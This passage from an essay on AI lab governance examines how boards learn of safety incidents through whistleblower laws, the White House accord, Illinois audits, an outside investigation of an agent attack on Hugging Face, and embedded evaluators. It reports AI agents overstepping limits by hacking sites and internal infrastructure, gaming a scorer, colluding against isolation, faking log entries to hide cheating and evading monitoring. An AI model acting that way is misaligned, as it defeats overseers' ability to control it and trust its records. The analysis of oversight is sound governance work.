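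The warning reached people who could act on it, and they delayed the release. It is unclear whether the SSC was among them. The committee may have demanded the delay, or executives may have chosen it themselves, perhaps because they expected the committee to refuse approval. OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution, since it had just had to apologise to Australia for its agents' actions. Christiano had been on the committee for less than three weeks, so it would be rash to credit him with the delay.

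The committee's power to stop a model even when it is within the risk thresholds would have been useful here. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities such as hacking. A model might stay below all of them and still go beyond its instructions.

The release of an earlier Astra model at the start of September may be a better test of the committee's expertise. Blumenthal wrote in his letter that OpenAI had acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor and more prone to trying to evade monitoring, and he asked why it had released such a model only weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. To answer that, a director would need to know how much harder the new design made monitoring and whether other safeguards could make up for it. Kolter could judge this, unlike most lay directors. If the committee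 approved the release, its reasons would be better evidence of the value of technical depth than anything now public about the intrusions.

A careful lawyer could have spotted another problem with the release. OpenAI had promised to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year, and to update it before any model reached the "critical" level of a dangerous ability. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI classed Astra as critical in hacking without having updated the framework since April 2025. The company had said on 18 August, after the intrusion, that it would update the framework. The framework was out of date even with specialists on the committee, though members may have been asking for an update in private.

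### When executives do not know either

Both main explanations assume that somebody in management has the information a board needs. The Medicare incident fits neither explanation for most of the summer, because it went unnoticed in OpenAI's logs. During that time, Altman could have answered every question from the SSC honestly without mentioning the incident.

Some staff had seen early signs of the Hugging Face attack, but there is no public evidence that senior executives had. The information may not have passed from staff to management, whereas Helen Toner's complaint about OpenAI in 2022-23 was that it did not pass from management to the board.

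The simple model of detection can include this by assuming that a lab notices only a fraction k of its own problems. The board's chance of detecting a problem is then k × a × b instead of a × b. With the earlier invented numbers, expert directors with strong information rights and candid executives detect 82% of problems if the lab notices all of them, but only 41% if it notices half. That is no better than non-experts would do with the same rights and equally candid executives at a lab that notices all its problems.

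OpenAI has since tried to raise k. Kwon told the inquiry that it now monitors models in real time during training, and that an alarm goes off if they misuse the internet. He said this had allowed OpenAI to alert the New South Wales government to another intrusion within 48 hours. That is a large improvement on 83 days, and it did not require a different board. But the intrusion still happened, and the claim comes from OpenAI.

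Labs can also search for incidents they missed. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases involving Australian government websites. If a chief executive tells the board "we know of no incidents" before such a search, the statement may be true but offer little reassurance.

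The directors are still partly responsible, because a board can require monitoring. Since the Boeing ruling, a board must similarly try to get regular reports on whatever is critical to the company. Specialists should be good at deciding what monitoring to require, because they know what a lab could measure but doesn't. This may be the best reason to have them on a lab's board, ahead of their ability to understand the board's papers.

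### Changes since October 2026

Christiano appears to be the committee's newest member, and OpenAI does not seem to have announced any change to the committee's powers. The Foundation must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but it does not have to publish the notice.

The main development has been outside the committee. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Because they will examine the monitoring systems, they could find problems that neither the executives nor the SSC knows about.

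The Group must also publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year. The first is due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose in it how the SSC learned of each safety incident and what the SSC did in response. The agreements with the attorneys general do not require that much detail.

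## Reports that reach directors without passing through executives

In the winter of 2022, OpenAI's outside directors learned that Microsoft was testing GPT-4 in India only because an employee stopped one of them in a corridor. Legislators and the labs have since created more dependable ways for bad news to reach boards without passing through executives. If the information explanation is right, these channels should help even boards with no specialists.

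| Channel | Who writes the report | Who receives it first | What executives can do to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff disclosures under a 2025 California law | An employee, with a response from the company | Whoever the company puts in charge of disclosures | Shape the response; wait up to three months |
| Reports under the White House accord of September 2026 | An internal team and an outside auditor | An independent board committee | Possibly see and change drafts |
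| Annual audits under a 2026 Illinois law | An outside auditor | The company | Choose the auditor, unless the board does |
| The August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face attack | Three outside researchers | OpenAI | Set the scope; redact non-public information |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | METR | Probably Anthropic, to check for confidential material | Redact a few kinds of information |

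### Staff disclosures

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to let certain employees report dangers or breaches of the Act anonymously. The companies must share these reports and their responses with officers and directors every quarter, according to the statute's text as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

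California's rule at least lets lay directors see where safety staff and the company disagree. It covers the disclosures themselves rather than management's summary of them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a similar Illinois duty to give officers and directors quarterly summaries. The law firm presents this as going beyond California's rule, but California already requires quarterly sharing, anonymity and monthly updates to the employee. If Illinois requires only summaries, directors there will depend on whoever writes them.

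When an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the disclosure with that person. But this exception does not forbid the company from showing the disclosure to an accused chief executive.

Only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents have the right to use the process, so an engineer who finds a problem outside their own work may not qualify. Contractors don't qualify either, although LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that frontier companies often use them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

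An employee who reports a danger must believe that it is specific and substantial and comes from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Reporting a breach of the Act may be easier. Companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a framework required a committee to approve tests like the one in India, an employee could report a missing approval without arguing that the test posed a catastrophic risk, and a director without technical expertise would understand the report.

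The process would probably not have helped before the Hugging Face attack. The staff who saw the agents' messages in May did not understand their significance, so they would not have known to report them. Even if someone had reported the suspicious activity on 27 June, the attack began two weeks later, and the directors might not have seen the report until the end of the following quarter.

Enforcement is also weak. The Act's penalties of up to $1 million apply if a company fails to publish required documents, report incidents or follow its framework, but not if it fails to pass a disclosure to its directors. An employee might be able to sue over that failure, but would first have to find out that the directors had never seen the disclosure.

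### Internal audit and the White House accord

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposed in 2023 that frontier developers set up internal audit teams. Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work. They report to the board, usually through its audit committee, rather than to the managers they check. Schuett argued that these teams could find weak safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and hear concerns from other staff.

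Auditors follow a schedule, so they examine things even when nobody has raised a concern. An auditor at OpenAI in spring 2026 who compared the company's full list of evaluations with the list of those it monitored would have found that some were running without monitoring. Making that comparison takes little technical expertise, though deciding which gaps matter takes more. But internal auditors are still under pressure, because they have careers and often stock at the company they audit. Boards can reduce that pressure by choosing the head of audit and setting that person's pay themselves.

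Six companies have promised something close to Schuett's proposal. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and designate an independent board committee. The committee is to receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from the auditors, according to the accord's wording as quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026).

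On paper, this is the most direct route to directors at any lab. It could make the most difference at Google, Meta and xAI, which have no separate body responsible for overseeing a mission. OpenAI could use its Safety and Security Committee, although that is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, not OpenAI Group's.

Under that wording, executives could read and change a report before the committee gets it. The companies have also asked the internal team both to check the controls and to make sure that problems get fixed. Internal auditors normally leave repairs to managers, because people who have fixed a fault have a reason to report that the fix worked.

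Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing, so the companies will choose their own auditors and methods. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month. Their board committees would "aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. If a committee first meets in January, executives will probably have already chosen the auditor who is supposed to report to it.

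### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than the accord by making outside audits compulsory. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

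Illinois addresses the shortage of expertise by requiring that the auditor have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier AI safety (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor's report must describe whether the company complied with the part of the law on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). A director without a technical background can act on a finding that the company broke its own rule.

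But the audit measures a company against standards the company wrote. A lab with a lax framework could pass every year, and directors would need some technical knowledge to see that the framework was the problem. A lay board might then feel safer than it should. This is how audits would be expected to fail if the expertise explanation is right.

Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, writes that developers will have to give auditors everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other apart from the audit fee. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, adds that the fee cannot depend on the audit's results.

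An auditor who wants to be rehired next year may still go easy on whoever does the hiring. To address this in financial audits, American law makes a listed company's audit committee, not its management, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. A lab's board could do the same with its safety auditor. It should also insist on the full report, because the company has to publish only a "high-level summary", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

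### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack. Their investigation is the best example so far of what outsiders can tell a board. They published a joint report the same week OpenAI released its own, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI invited them for two days at the end of July and two more visits in August, six days in all. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They could question staff and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI gave them the agents' message board and, eventually, about 1,300 transcripts of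 the agents' actions and reasoning.

For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They said in their draft reports that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a much broader set for the third visit, which they say greatly strengthened the report. A lay director reading the first draft might not have known to ask how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts. But the investigators could not make OpenAI hand over the rest, so their expertise was useful only because the company cooperated.

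OpenAI kept control of several other things:

- It defined the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. This left out the message boards that agents had been using since May, and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure.
- The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They excluded how well the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs had worked.
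- OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It limited the published report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100.
- The investigators could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

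METR had asked for more than this in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators need, including the ability to run every model involved and to search its training data for similar incidents. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticized OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes.

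Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgment calls while drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but a board should probably expect investigators to be a little gentler when they need the company's invitation.

The report gave the public an outside account of what the agents did and why. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They also found that agents had tried to conceal their cheating and, in about 7% of the transcripts, had faked some entries to show a different command from the one they had run. OpenAI drew partly on this work in its own report, so comparing the two would understate the investigators' contribution. But the investigators did not see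 OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

A non-specialist could follow most of these findings. Directors would not need technical training to be alarmed that about 1,200 agents communicated when OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. But they might pass over the 7% figure, particularly since the investigators found only small-scale tests. A specialist would be more likely to see that OpenAI relies on such records to learn what its agents have done, and that agents able to fake a few entries might later fake important ones.

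The investigators also had far too much to read, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The investigators caught it making errors and accepting other agents' excuses, and said they could not rule out that it had misled them. A lay reader can follow their explanation, but would need some technical expertise to decide how much to discount the results.

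A bigger gap for directors was that the investigation did not cover who at OpenAI knew what, when they knew it, or whether they told the board. If the SSC read the private version, it learned more about the agents than the public did, but it still got no independent account of how management behaved.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic has since given METR much more freedom. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with continuing access to its systems and staff. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun.

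Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though the company can redact limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of how its models are built. It can redact only those categories, and METR can publicly object to any redaction it thinks is unjustified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

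These terms take away most of the control OpenAI had over the August investigation. The exception for privileged information could still matter, because companies often have lawyers direct investigations of serious incidents, which can make the resulting documents privileged. METR might then be unable to publish some of the most important evidence.

UA.News describes three tiers of Anthropic evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's permission but see less than METR does. Those in the bottom tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

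METR's results will be public, so Anthropic's directors and trustees can read them, but the company may already have released the model in question by then. The findings should reach directors sooner under the White House accord, in which Anthropic promised that a board committee would receive reports from outside evaluators. This will most likely be the board's safety and risk committee. The promise does not cover the trustees. They could presumably ask for METR's findings under their right to request information, but it would be simpler for Anthropic to let METR send every report to them and the committee at the same time.

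METR is also one of the four organisations OpenAI has chosen. Using the same evaluator makes the two labs easier to compare, but a flaw in METR's methods could mislead the overseers of both.

Some security specialists doubt that such a small team can do the job. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He thinks the team will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but Krell notes that those examiners work in bigger teams and have decades of practice behind them. He is right that METR will miss things, but six people working inside the company will see far more than a director who visits a few times a year.

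Labs also have a legitimate security reason to be careful about which outside evaluators they give access to. METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker had stolen one of its access keys after a researcher's home-made dashboard stopped checking who was logging in. The key gave access only to public models. In reviewing its security incidents, METR also found that some sensitive model outputs had been exposed in principle, though it believes nobody took them. A lab that wanted to keep evaluators out for other reasons could easily cite incidents like these.

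### Directors who hire their own experts

Directors who lack technical expertise can also hire their own advisers. Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation could use their existing rights to resources to do this. An adviser who works for the directors can answer their specific questions as they arise, which a published report or an annual audit may not do.

Suppose Anthropic's trustees suspect that a new model behaves well only when it can tell it is being tested. They could give two specialists the full test results and ask each separately for a page on how confident they are and what would change their minds. If both are reassured, the trustees have better grounds for confidence than management's word. If the specialists disagree, that may be reason enough to ask for more tests before the release.

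This would cost more than most boards spend on advice. The three investigators at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days, not counting anyone's time. They also depended on OpenAI for their tools, and its automated filters against hacking interfered with their analysis until the company switched the filters off for them. Advisers who use a lab's models to study its records need a promise that the lab won't limit their access partway through.

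The usual objection is that whoever chooses the adviser controls the advice. This is a serious problem when executives choose, and it remains when directors do, because lay directors may know few specialists and ask the chief scientist to recommend one. Directors may also want a reassuring answer, or may publish only a summary, as OpenAI's new board did with WilmerHale's findings.

But choosing the adviser is only one way to control the result. At OpenAI in August, the investigators were well-known specialists with a reputation for independence, and the company still shaped the report by setting its scope and redacting parts of it. A board can therefore weaken the objection by settling the adviser's questions, access, pay and right to publish before anyone picks the adviser. It can also let an outside critic nominate one of two advisers.

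Lay directors can check some of this themselves by asking the adviser to list every document, model or interview the company refused or delayed, and every question it excluded. Wijk and colleagues published much of this information about their own investigation. A director who couldn't follow the analysis of the transcripts could still read that information and ask why the company's safeguards were out of scope.

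DeepMind Health, the medical division of Google's AI lab, tried a version of this in London. In 2016 DeepMind appointed nine unpaid independent reviewers, chaired by Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament. Most came from medicine, policy or business rather than AI. They could question staff, see how the division worked, and commission outside experts with money from DeepMind. They used some of that money to hire a security firm to test the division's systems, and they published their reports.

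DeepMind chose the reviewers and paid for their work, but in 2018 they still warned that the company could gain excessive monopoly power over health services and asked it to be clearer about its business model. That November, Google announced that it was absorbing the division's main product team, and the panel ended. The reviewers had enough access and money to find and publish problems, but no contract required Google to keep them on.
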